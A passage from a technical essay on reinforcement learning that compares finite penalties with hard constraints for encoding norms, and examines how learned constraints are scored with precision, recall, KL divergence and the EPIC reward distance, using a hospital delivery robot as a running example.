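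The argument is convincing where every course of action carries some risk, but weaker where the robot can wait or keep its distance. Massiani and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If there are none, they recommend a limit on risk. Such a limit is an imperfect substitute for a prohibition because it counts accidents and deliberate entries alike. If a hospital allows one entry per hundred deliveries to accommodate accidents, a robot that never has accidents could deliberately enter once per hundred deliveries and stay within the limit.

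In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) keep the penalty and change the definition of safety. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, even if that probability is above zero. This gives the robot a reason to prefer a risk of 0.001% to one of 1%. They argue that a separate cost function is as hard to design as a reward function, and that commonly used cost limits still allow too many violations. They appeal to the "reward hypothesis", the view that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single reward signal, and conclude that designers should look for a large enough penalty instead of adding a constraint.

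Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for reaching an unsafe state at

min { R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }.

D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. C here stands for controllability, which is how much the agent's choices affect the probability of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome. The result has the same structure as g/q, since it divides the most the agent could gain over a whole run by the difference its choices make to the risk. Suppose rewards lie between −0.1 and 1 and runs last at most 20 steps on average. The reward at unsafe states must then be below −22 when C = 1 and below −2,200 when C = 0.01.

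The paper proves that any lower reward yields a safe policy, whatever the task. Its claim that any higher reward yields an unsafe policy is too strong as stated. If the safe route earns more than the unsafe one, the agent takes the safe route even without a penalty, as in the first version of Massiani's satellite.

In practice the agent estimates the penalty from its own predictions of future reward while it learns. In a grid where random slips could push the agent into lava, the estimated penalty and the failure rate both grew as slips became more common, since some accidents were unavoidable. In a harder navigation task, the method failed far less often than two constraint-based methods whose limit on violations was set to zero, although it earned less reward. As a model for norms, the method is narrow because it covers only violations that end the run, whereas a robot that cuts through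 the ward can carry on with its delivery. Massiani and colleagues note that their own theorem extends to failures that do not end the run if the penalty is even larger.

### How often an agent with a finite penalty can violate

A penalty too small to prevent every violation still limits how often they happen. Let G be the extra task reward that an agent could earn per run by ignoring the norm, compared with the best course that never breaks it. An optimal agent cannot lose more than G to penalties on average, because it would then do better by complying. If it pays λ in each run that contains a violation,

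P(violation) ≤ G / λ.

With 10 points at stake, B's robot violates the norm in at most 1% of deliveries and C's robot in at most 67%, regardless of how the hospital's doors behave. Both bounds assume that the robot has some course of action that never violates the norm.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) prove results of this kind for accumulated costs. Their agent tracks its total costs as part of its state and receives a penalty if the total for a run exceeds a limit. A penalty of at least G/α on every offending run is enough to keep the share of such runs at or below α. This penalty grows without bound as α approaches zero, and an infinite penalty is equivalent to requiring every run to stay within the limit. A finite penalty of this size may make the agent more cautious than α requires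 and reduce its task reward.

### Why a penalty cannot stand in for a budget

If the true norm is a budget, there may be no penalty that reproduces it. Massiani and colleagues show this with a small example in which γ = 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. The agent chooses the probability θ of taking a rewarding but forbidden action. Its discounted reward and discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1.

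With a penalty p in place of the limit, the agent maximises 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p), since the penalty arrives one step later:

- If p is below 10, the agent always takes the forbidden action, and its risk is ten times the limit.
- If p is above 10, it never takes the action and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed.
- If p is exactly 10, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally good, so the optimal policies include the correct one along with all the others.

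No penalty makes every optimal policy acceptable. The standard duality theorem for constrained MDPs guarantees that at some penalty, here 10, the correct policy is among the optimal ones, but a learning algorithm may still find one of the others. A zero limit avoids this problem because it amounts to confining the agent to the viable states, where a deterministic policy is enough.

A different kind of penalty, the exact penalty from optimisation theory, can reproduce a budget. It subtracts κ · max(0, J − b) from the reward, where J is the policy's expected total cost and b is the budget. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a short proof that this gives the same solutions as the budget if κ exceeds λ*, the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the budget grows. The proof assumes that the reward is concave, that the cost is convex, and that some policy has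 J strictly below b. In Massiani's example, each extra unit of risk adds one unit of reward, so λ* = 1 and any κ above 1 makes θ = 0.1 the only optimum.

The exact penalty works because it applies only to the amount by which the policy's average exceeds the budget. An ordinary reward function has to penalize each violation as it happens, even when the average is within budget. κ is therefore a different quantity from the penalty per entry that learners B and C return, and an evaluator should not compare the two on one scale.

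Whether a finite penalty is enough also depends on its shape. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the exact method to neural-network policies and notes that a finite κ is enough, whereas squared penalties and logarithmic barriers need a penalty term that goes to infinity. With a squared penalty, an agent that exceeds its budget by a small amount δ gains about λ*δ and incurs a penalty of κδ². The gain is larger when δ is small enough, and the agent does best by exceeding the budget by λ*/(2κ). With λ* = 10 and κ = 1,000 the excess is 0.005, and no finite κ reduces it to zero. Squared penalties remain in use because they are smooth. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses one in its main algorithm but prefers the exact form for analysing non-smooth problems.

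Some norm learners use penalties only as a tool for calculation. Gaurav and colleagues alternate between finding the best policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint so that earlier policies break it while the expert does not. They use an exact-style penalty for the adjustment because the more common Lagrangian approach oscillated in their tests. The penalty's weight λ is a setting of the algorithm and does not measure how serious a violation is. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) estimates a demonstrator's objective when the safety limits are hard but the demonstrations are noisy. Standard methods require knowing exactly when a limit was binding, which noise obscures, so the paper replaces the limits with exact penalties. In both cases, the true limit can be absolute even though the method uses a finite penalty.

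### Agents that choose with noise

The theorems of Massiani and Thomas concern agents that optimise exactly. Under the exponential model of noisy choice, a finite penalty never brings violations down to zero. To keep the probability of a violation at or below δ when the gain is g, the penalty must be at least

λ = g + ln((1 − δ) / δ).

With 10 points at stake, the required penalty is 14.6 for a 1% chance of violation and 23.8 for one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction in that chance adds only about 2.3 points. But when the environment makes a tempting act ten times less likely to end in a violation, the penalty needed to deter it is ten times as large. Offsetting noise in the agent's choices therefore takes a much smaller increase in the penalty than offsetting chance in the environment, at least while the agent follows its rewards fairly closely. If it weighs them only a tenth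 as heavily (β = 0.1), the penalty for one in a million rises to 148.

*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and proves that penalties for failure can bring such an agent arbitrarily close to one under a true constraint. In its experiments, these agents also kept away from the edge of the forbidden region, because they favour states with many safe options. As the penalty grows, noisy agents therefore approach constrained behaviour gradually instead of switching to it at a sharp threshold. A hard constraint still differs in kind from a penalty, since it removes the forbidden action before the agent makes its random choice. It offers no such protection if the noise affects the agent's movements instead of its choices.

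### Very large penalties in training

Even if larger penalties never harm an optimal controller, Massiani and colleagues warn that an enormous one can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a neural-network controller. A network's estimates for safe and unsafe states depend on the same parameters, so a huge penalty on the unsafe states can distort the estimates for the safe ones.

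*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) similarly reports that penalty methods need careful tuning, often with large penalty factors, and otherwise produce agents that are too cautious or keep violating. It adds that large factors can amplify errors in the estimated gradients. The paper's comparison on nine simulated tasks, each with a cost limit of 25, shows both excessive caution and continued violations. IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, exceeded the limit in eight tasks, with an average cost of 30.4 in one involving a humanoid robot. EPO, which learns an adaptive penalty, stayed within the limit in eight, but its cost in the five locomotion tasks was only 10.9 to 19.2, and it earned less reward than CSPO in four of them. The researchers were comparing their own method with its competitors. The penalties also apply to average cost above a budget, so the results are only indirect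 evidence about penalties per violation.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains comparison agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per violation. For a simulated quadrotor, the penalty agent started from a policy that could already follow a path, to avoid poor early exploration. Without such help, an agent that meets large losses before it has found any reward may learn to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) tests the extreme case by training with a penalty and no reward for completing the task. Task success fell to zero in every run. Training on task reward alone solved the task but left many violations. The combination that reliably achieved both task success and compliance also gave credit for fulfilling the requirement and began with a few compliant demonstrations. The experiment removed the task reward instead of raising the penalty, but a penalty much larger than the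 reward could also push training toward task failure.

Such failures complicate any score based on behaviour. An agent trained on B's penalty of 1,000 may do worse than one trained on a penalty of 100 even in deliveries where both penalties are sufficient, and the difference would reflect the training rather than the learned norm. Designers can reduce this dependence on training by enforcing the constraint separately, as *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) does. It shows that if the penalty is large enough and a feasible policy exists, some control inputs close to the optimal policy's satisfy the constraint strictly and still make progress on the task. But a policy learned from penalties only approximates the optimal one and is not guaranteed to avoid violations, least of all in situations unlike those in training. The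 controller therefore uses the learned policy as a guide and enforces the constraint as an explicit limit.

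## What happens when learned penalties are converted into rules before scoring?

An evaluator can compare the learned norms directly with the true ones, without training an agent, so that the quality of training doesn't affect the score. This usually involves converting every output into a list of rules. The evaluator chooses a cut-off, treats any penalty above it as a prohibition, discards the rest, and checks the resulting list against the true one.

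A learned rule that is on the true list is a true positive, and one that isn't is a false positive. A true rule that the learner missed is a false negative. Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of learned rules that are correct, and recall is the share of true rules that the learner found.

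In the hospital, the true list has one entry, the ban on entering the ward. Learner A's rule needs no conversion, but the recall of B (penalty 1,000) and C (penalty 15) depends on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Recall of A | Recall of B | Recall of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 15 and 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the cut-off is below 15, the 985-point difference between B and C does not affect the score. Raising the cut-off from 14 to 16 changes C from a perfect answer to a complete miss, even though C's robot behaves the same way.

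An evaluator has a clear justification for setting the cut-off at the largest gain the robot will ever be offered for entering the ward, at least where a single choice leads straight into it. Every penalty above that cut-off is large enough to keep an exact optimiser out, so the converted rule correctly describes what the optimiser will do. B and C both pass if the largest gain is 10 points, but only B passes if it is 200. Researchers have usually chosen their cut-offs on other grounds.

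### From a penalty to a probability

Glazier and colleagues needed a conversion to compare their penalty learner, MESC-IRL, with Scobee and Sastry's hard-constraint method. MESC-IRL estimates a penalty λ for each possible constraint and measures it against σ, a pooled standard deviation of the rewards:

ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(λ − σ)/σ)), with σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²) / 2).

Here σ_N is the standard deviation of the rewards in the original task, and σ_C is the standard deviation after the learned penalties are subtracted. The paper interprets ζ as the probability that a move is forbidden. A penalty equal to σ gives a ζ of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 accepts penalties above about 1.4σ, and one of 0.7 accepts those above about 1.8σ. Multiplying every reward and penalty by ten leaves ζ unchanged, so ζ does not depend on the units used.

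ζ works less well as a probability. A penalty of zero still gives a ζ of 0.27, and a very large penalty raises σ_C, which partly offsets the penalty's effect on ζ. Suppose that one in ten of the robot's possible moves leads into the ward, that these moves earn the same task reward on average as the others, and that σ_N is 5. Then ζ is 0.82 for C's penalty of 15 and 0.976 for B's penalty of 1,000. No larger penalty could raise ζ noticeably above 0.976, so an evaluator who set the cut-off at 0.98 would reject penalties of any size.

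Glazier and colleagues ran the comparison on Scobee and Sastry's own grid of 81 cells, with hard constraints and deterministic moves. They generated 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations and averaged the results. They measured the false positive rate and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the behaviour predicted by the learned rules is from the demonstrations.

MESC-IRL did best on the two measures together with a cut-off that required ζ to be at least 0.6. Cut-offs above 0.7 produced fewer false positives but a worse divergence, because the program treated too few states as constrained. According to *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, the 0.6 version beat Scobee and Sastry's method when there were few demonstrations and roughly matched it when there were more.

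Scobee and Sastry also use a cut-off: they stop adding rules when another rule would reduce the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. They chose 0.1 as a good balance between false positives and fit, after averaging results over 10 independent draws of demonstrations for each setting. Both groups chose their thresholds on the same grid they used for testing, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform with a threshold fixed in advance.

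Scobee and Sastry define the "false positive rate" as the share of selected constraints that are not true constraints, which is 1 minus precision. In most other fields, the term means the share of permitted things that the learner wrongly bans. Glazier and colleagues' encoding has 92 candidate constraints (81 cells, 8 directions of movement and 3 colours). If five of them are true constraints and a learner bans four things, one of them wrongly, its false positive rate is 25% by Scobee and Sastry's definition and about 1% by the more common one.

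### The missing false negatives

Glazier and colleagues left false negatives out of their main comparison, partly because Scobee and Sastry had done the same. They also argue that false negatives can mislead, since demonstrations carry no information about blocked cells that no reasonable path goes near.

The argument is sound for a fixed start and goal, but the same paper proposes transferring learned constraints to new grids with different starts and goals, where a path may well go through those cells. If false negatives aren't counted, a learner can also improve its score by returning fewer rules, because one that returns almost none will produce almost no false positives. In the MESC-IRL tests, only the divergence showed this problem, when the cut-off rose above 0.7.

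A workshop version of the study by Glazier and colleagues reported false negatives for graded constraints. Its text describes a strong decrease in both false positives and false negatives as demonstrations accumulate, but in its plots only the false positive rate falls, from as much as 0.12 towards zero. The false negative rate stays between about 0.08 and 0.10. More demonstrations from the same tasks mostly removed false rules and did little to reveal missing ones.

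Those tests needed a graded definition of error. They counted a false positive wherever a place with no true constraint had a learned ζ that exceeded the true ζ by more than a margin χ. The tests used random grids with six constrained states each, and χ = 0.2 gave the fewest false positives. This is expected, since a wider margin allows larger errors. If the true ζ comes from the same formula, it is 0.27 wherever there is no constraint, so a learner could assign such a place a probability of up to 0.47 without it counting as a false positive. Every true penalty in these tests was 50 points, so the results show that the method can locate constraints of that size, but not whether it can tell a penalty of 15 from one of 1,000.

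### Rules inferred from a community

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, apply a cut-off to beliefs instead of penalties. In their simulated orchard, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents follow up to five norms, such as one that requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps. It starts by giving each of 68 candidate rules a 5% probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and counts a rule as learned when its probability reaches 95%.

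The table gives the average precision and recall after the 300 steps. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of false rules per run, calculated from those averages.

| Norms in force | Precision | Recall | False rules (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 9 |

Precision is five times as high with five norms as with one, mostly because there are more true norms to find, while the number of false rules the learner adopts stays about the same. Precision figures from communities with different numbers of norms are therefore hard to compare. With five norms in force, precision fell as observation continued, from 0.47 after a quarter of the episode to 0.32 at the end, while recall rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

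Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons for the low precision. The newcomer sometimes mistook a regularity of the environment for a norm. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden at such times. It also adopted rules that overlap logically, because the program updates its belief in each rule separately.

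When rules overlap, precision understates how well the learner understands them. A cleaner who must act when the river is more than 30% dirty must also act when it is more than 40% dirty. The list of candidates contains seven versions of this duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60%, and the 30% version implies the other six. A newcomer that adopted all seven would believe nothing false, but its precision on them would be 1/7, or 0.14.

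A similar mismatch arises in safety problems. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that constraint learners recover all the states from which failure is inevitable, including those where it has not yet happened. If a hospital robot is rolling towards a forbidden ward too fast to stop, a learner that forbids this approach is right, but an evaluator whose true list contains only the ward will record a false positive. The states from which failure is inevitable also depend on the system that produced the demonstrations, so a robot with better brakes would need a different list. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) found that its method marked states leading to failure as unsafe in a simulated pendulum, and counted those labels as accurate.

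### Confidence and weight

A cut-off can apply to confidence, which is how sure the learner is that a norm exists, or to weight, which is how much reward an agent should give up to respect the norm. Suppose one learner is 99% sure of a norm with a penalty of 2, and another is 60% sure of a norm with a penalty of 1,000. A cut-off of 95% on confidence keeps only the first norm, while a cut-off of 100 on weight keeps only the second.

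Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's program learns only how confident to be that each norm exists. The researchers fixed the penalty in advance at 1 point for each violated prohibition, the same size as the reward for eating one apple. An agent that is completely certain of a prohibition could therefore still break it for two apples. The recall of 0.83 measures the share of norms the newcomer recognised, not whether those norms are absolute. Their general model does combine confidence and penalty, by subtracting each norm's probability multiplied by its penalty, so an agent that is 50% sure of a 2-point norm acts like one that is certain of a 1-point norm.

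MESC-IRL has the opposite problem. Glazier and colleagues describe ζ as a belief that a move is forbidden, but they calculate it from the size of the penalty, so this "probability" is the penalty's weight on a different scale. Even if a great deal of evidence established a penalty of exactly half a standard deviation, ζ would be 0.38 and a cut-off of 0.6 would reject the norm. A large penalty would pass even if it were estimated from a handful of demonstrations.

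The program in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) estimates two separate values for each feature of the environment, a yes-or-no indicator of whether it is a constraint and a penalty weight. It tries random changes to either estimate and tends to keep those that fit a person's ranking of the demonstrations. In one test, a moving point had to avoid two regions with true penalties of 10 and 100. A plain ranking would show only that entering the region with the penalty of 100 is worse, so the person also indicates the size of the gaps between good, bad and very bad groups of demonstrations.

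An evaluator could score the indicators with precision and recall and then score the weights separately. The two are not fully separable, however, because a constraint with a weight near zero affects behaviour no more than one whose indicator is "no". Because the method assumes all constraints carry finite penalties, an indicator of "yes" means only that some penalty exists, which is a much weaker claim than that the behaviour is prohibited.

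Some recent methods include the cut-off in the definition of a constraint. Zhang and colleagues train a network that gives each state and action a number, and any number above zero counts as a violation, however large it is. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* tests its learned constraints by how accurately they classify sampled states, 27,000 of them in one experiment. Counting errors is reasonable for these methods because they are meant only to find the boundary. But recall should be reported alongside accuracy, because if 2% of the sampled states are forbidden, a learner that forbids nothing is 98% accurate.

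### When the divergence becomes infinite

KL divergence avoids the need for a list, since it compares behaviour. If P(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and Q(ξ) is the probability that the learned model gives it, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ξ) ln( P(ξ) / Q(ξ) ).

Scobee and Sastry decide when to stop adding constraints by using the KL divergence from the distribution of the demonstrations, P, to the distribution the model predicts, Q. They prefer it to the likelihood of the whole record because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But a hard constraint gives every violation zero probability, as in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021). If even one demonstration ξ enters a forbidden state, P(ξ) is positive and Q(ξ) is zero, so the divergence is infinite.

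Applying a cut-off to learned penalties can produce rules that prohibit demonstrated moves, because a move that somebody demonstrated once may still have a large learned penalty. Constraint-learning methods such as Scobee and Sastry's and that of *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) avoid this on the data they learn from, because they reject any constraint that a demonstration breaks. New demonstrations may still break the constraints they learn.

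Suppose the evaluator tests the three hospital learners on 447 new deliveries, each with 10 points at stake, and a nurse enters the ward during one of them. If the shortcut and the detour are the only options, the exponential model of noisy choice gives the following divergences.

| Learned model | Predicted chance of entry | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A, "never enter" | 0 | infinite |
| B, penalty of 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁰ | 2.20 |
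| C, penalty of 15 | 0.67% | 0.0020 |
| A, smoothed with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.036 |
| A, smoothed with a floor of 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |

Without that one entry, the divergence would be zero for A, practically zero for B and 0.0067 for C. A single event out of 447 reverses the ranking of the three learners and gives the learner with the correct rule an infinitely bad score.

The last two rows show the standard remedy, smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small positive probability. *Inference in conditioned dynamics through causality restoration* (2022) uses it for models of epidemics, where a simulated epidemic that contradicts an exact observation has a log-probability of minus infinity, which would stop the fitting procedure. The paper therefore accepts violations with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and notes that the fitted model then gives a tiny probability to events that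 break the constraint.

Smoothing is harmless when it only keeps a calculation running, but in a score it changes the answer being tested. At a gain of 10 points, a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ has the same effect as a penalty of about 33, so the evaluator is no longer scoring "never enter". A now does far better than B only because its smoothed rule is weaker than B's penalty. A also beats C with a floor of 0.001 but not with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, even though the demonstrations and the learned rule are the same. An evaluator who smooths should report the floor, and ideally estimate it from how often people break the rule by mistake, which would make it a checkable claim about human error.

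Swapping P and Q in the formula doesn't solve the problem, because the divergence then becomes infinite whenever the model allows a trajectory that is missing from the record. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for its graded constraints. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. On the 447 deliveries, it is 0.00078 for both A and B and 0.00058 for C. These values are finite, but they don't distinguish a prohibition from a penalty of 1,000, since both predict almost the same behaviour when only 10 points are at stake.

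## What do distances between reward functions say about a prohibition?

Penalties of 15 and 1,000 points produce almost the same behaviour when little is at stake, but they make the reward functions different. An evaluator can compare such functions with a reward distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed what they believe was the first such distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

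Judging a learned reward by the behaviour of an agent trained on it can mislead in two ways. Training can fail even when the reward is right, and the agent can behave well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a hospital wants its robot to prefer serving the pharmacy to the kitchen, and the kitchen to the laundry, but the learned reward swaps the last two. The robot still goes to the pharmacy, and the error appears only when the pharmacy is closed and the robot goes to the laundry instead of the kitchen.

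### How EPIC works

Two reward functions that differ only in scale or by potential shaping make the same policies optimal. Without discounting, for example, shaping can move a 1,000-point penalty from when the robot enters the ward to when it leaves, and the totals stay the same if every delivery ends outside the ward.

EPIC first removes shaping. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is

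Canon(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′) ],

where S and S′ are random states and U is a random action. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the value it assigns to each state. The average reward for leaving s also contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the second part. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), and adding γ times that average cancels the first part. The last term removes constants.

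The evaluator then chooses a coverage distribution, which gives a weight to each possible transition, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards under those weights. Correlation ignores scale. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The distance between two reward functions can reveal differences that don't show up in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid, which have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth losing a point to stay away from cells with a 4-point penalty. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, while a test of behaviour in the grid without slips would find no difference.

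EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret, the true reward that an agent loses by optimising the learned reward R₂ instead of the true reward R₁. In a finite environment,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R₁‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under the coverage distribution. K must be large enough that, at every step, neither optimal policy makes any transition with probability greater than K times that transition's weight. With K and R₁ fixed, the regret goes to zero as the distance does. The bound applies to any transition probabilities that meet the condition on K, including those of environments the evaluator has never tried.

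In a simulated maze, agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one, had similar average returns of −5.5 and −5.6. Two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −27 and −31. The results split the same way when the researchers moved the wall. However, the maze tested whether an agent could reach a goal, not whether it obeyed a norm.

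### A stand-in for minus infinity

A prohibition written as a reward is minus infinity. If the coverage distribution gives the forbidden act any weight, the average reward is minus infinity, the variance is infinite, and the correlation is undefined because it is infinity divided by infinity. EPIC's definitions cover only bounded rewards. The evaluator has to replace learner A's "never enter" with a finite penalty before comparing it with anything.

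A small example makes the consequences easy to calculate. An agent in a single state chooses among 101 actions, to which the coverage distribution gives equal weight. Fifty actions are worth +1, fifty are worth −1, and the last is forbidden. The forbidden action has no task value and carries a penalty λ. With a discount factor of zero, removing shaping just subtracts the average from every reward, which doesn't affect the correlation. For two rewards with the same task values and penalties λ and μ,

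ρ = (101 + λμ) / √((101 + λ²)(101 + μ²)).

| First reward | Second reward | EPIC distance | Same best actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 100,000 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Penalty of 15 | Penalty of 1,000 | 0.286 | Yes |
| Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 1,000, task values reversed | 0.010 | No |

In the first row, the break-even stakes differ by a factor of 100, yet the distance is almost zero. In the last row, the distance is only 0.010, even though the second agent will choose the action that ranks worst among those permitted under the first reward. If the true penalty were 1,000, the EPIC distance would make this agent's reward look far more accurate than learner C's, although C's penalty of 15 leads to the right choice here.

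This happens because the variance depends on the square of the penalty. The variance of each reward is proportional to 101 + λ², where the 101 comes from the task and the λ² from the penalty. A penalty of 15 accounts for 69% of the variance, and a penalty of 1,000 accounts for 99.99%. With a penalty of 1,000, the reward function consists of one very low value and a hundred values that are nearly equal by comparison. Any two such functions correlate almost perfectly if they agree on which action is forbidden.

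The regret bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. For the reversed pair, K is 101 and ‖R₁‖ is about 99.5, so the bound is 1,616 points. The actual regret is 2 points, and the largest possible loss, from choosing the forbidden action, is 1,001.

If respecting an absolute prohibition matters more than anything in the task, that is a fair reason to rank any compliant agent above any violator. It doesn't justify the small distance, which gives two compliant agents nearly the same score even though one does the task and the other does the opposite.

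The choice of stand-in for the true prohibition also matters when the task values are right. The next table gives the distances of B's penalty (1,000) and C's penalty (15) from several stand-ins.

| Stand-in for the prohibition | Distance of B | Distance of C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.226 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.243 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.291 |

C scores better than B if the stand-in is below about 32, and worse above that. EPIC improves on plain subtraction, which favoured C with a stand-in of 100. EPIC's results also approach limits as the stand-in grows, 0.005 for B and 0.291 for C, so an evaluator might be tempted to use these limits instead of choosing a number.

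But in the limit, the supposedly correct reward no longer reflects the task. It gives the prohibited action a low value and all hundred permitted actions the same higher value. B's distance from this reward is 0.005, and so is the distance of a learner with B's penalty and reversed task values.

When several actions are forbidden and very large penalties stand in for the prohibitions, EPIC in effect compares two lists of forbidden actions. If the true and learned rewards assign the same large penalty to every action they forbid, and those actions have little weight in the coverage distribution, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), with each action counted by its weight. A learner that finds one of two equally weighted prohibitions and invents none has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives a correlation of about 0.71 and a distance of about 0.38. This is a reasonable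 way to score a list of rules, but it ignores the information about penalties that made a reward distance attractive.

### When the coverage distribution leaves out the forbidden act

The weight of the forbidden action was 1 in 101 only because the example gave every action the same weight. If its weight is p and the other actions share the rest equally, the correlation becomes

ρ = (1 + pλμ) / √((1 + pλ²)(1 + pμ²)).

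| Weight of the forbidden action | No penalty and 1,000 | 15 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 100,000 | 1,000, task values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 101 | 0.704 | 0.286 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.671 | 0.614 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.383 | 0.376 | 0.378 | 0.707 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.633 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reducing the weight lets the task affect the score again but gradually removes the norm's effect. At a weight of 1 in 100 million, a learner that missed the norm completely is only 0.050 away from one with a penalty of 1,000. At a weight of zero, the penalty has no effect.

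A weight of 1 in a million works fairly well for a penalty of 1,000, because the penalty and the task then contribute equally to the variance. In general, a penalty of λ requires a weight of p = 1/λ² for this balance, so a penalty of 100,000 requires a weight of 1 in 10 billion. No single coverage distribution suits both penalties, and the evaluator would have to know the size of the penalty before choosing how to measure it.

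Such small weights also make estimates of the distance unreliable, because evaluators usually estimate it from a sample. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions in their main experiments. If the forbidden action had a weight of 1 in a million, about 97% of samples that size would not include it. In those samples, the estimated distance between no penalty and a penalty of 1,000 would be zero instead of 0.383. If the action appeared once, its weight in the sample would be about thirty times too high, and the estimate would rise to about 0.64.

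They demonstrated the problem with a reward function called Mirage, which they designed to defeat reward distances. It matches the true reward of the maze except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the real goal does. Agents trained on it averaged −30.4, against −5.2 for the true reward. The measured distance depended on who had explored the maze to generate the coverage distribution:

- With random exploration, Mirage was 0.017 from the truth, closer than the learned reward that had produced a return of −5.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, because the sample contained so few visits to the spot.
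- With an expert's routes, the distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself.
- With a mixture of expert and random moves, which often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal, the distance was 0.397.

The distance fails for a learner that misses a prohibition for the same reason it fails for Mirage, even though the learner omits a true deterrent and Mirage adds a false attraction. The result for the expert's routes is especially relevant to norms. If the evaluator takes the coverage distribution from the hospital's compliant deliveries, entering the ward has zero weight, so a learner that never found the norm can score as well as one that did.

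The EPIC paper recommends covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones. When evaluating a norm, an evaluator should count violations as plausible, because a badly trained robot might commit them even though nobody in the record does. She therefore has to add them deliberately and choose their weight, which the tables above depend on.

Learned rewards are also least reliable in the places that compliant agents avoid. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this in a simulated pair of rooms where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The agents that generated the training data mostly stayed there, so the data contained little evidence about the outer room. The neural networks trained on it sometimes assigned the outer room falsely high rewards. Some new agents trained from scratch on these rewards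 did much better than the original agents, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five networks removed the failures. A coverage distribution based on the original agents' behaviour would give the outer room little weight, so a reward distance could easily miss the false rewards there.

### What later distances change

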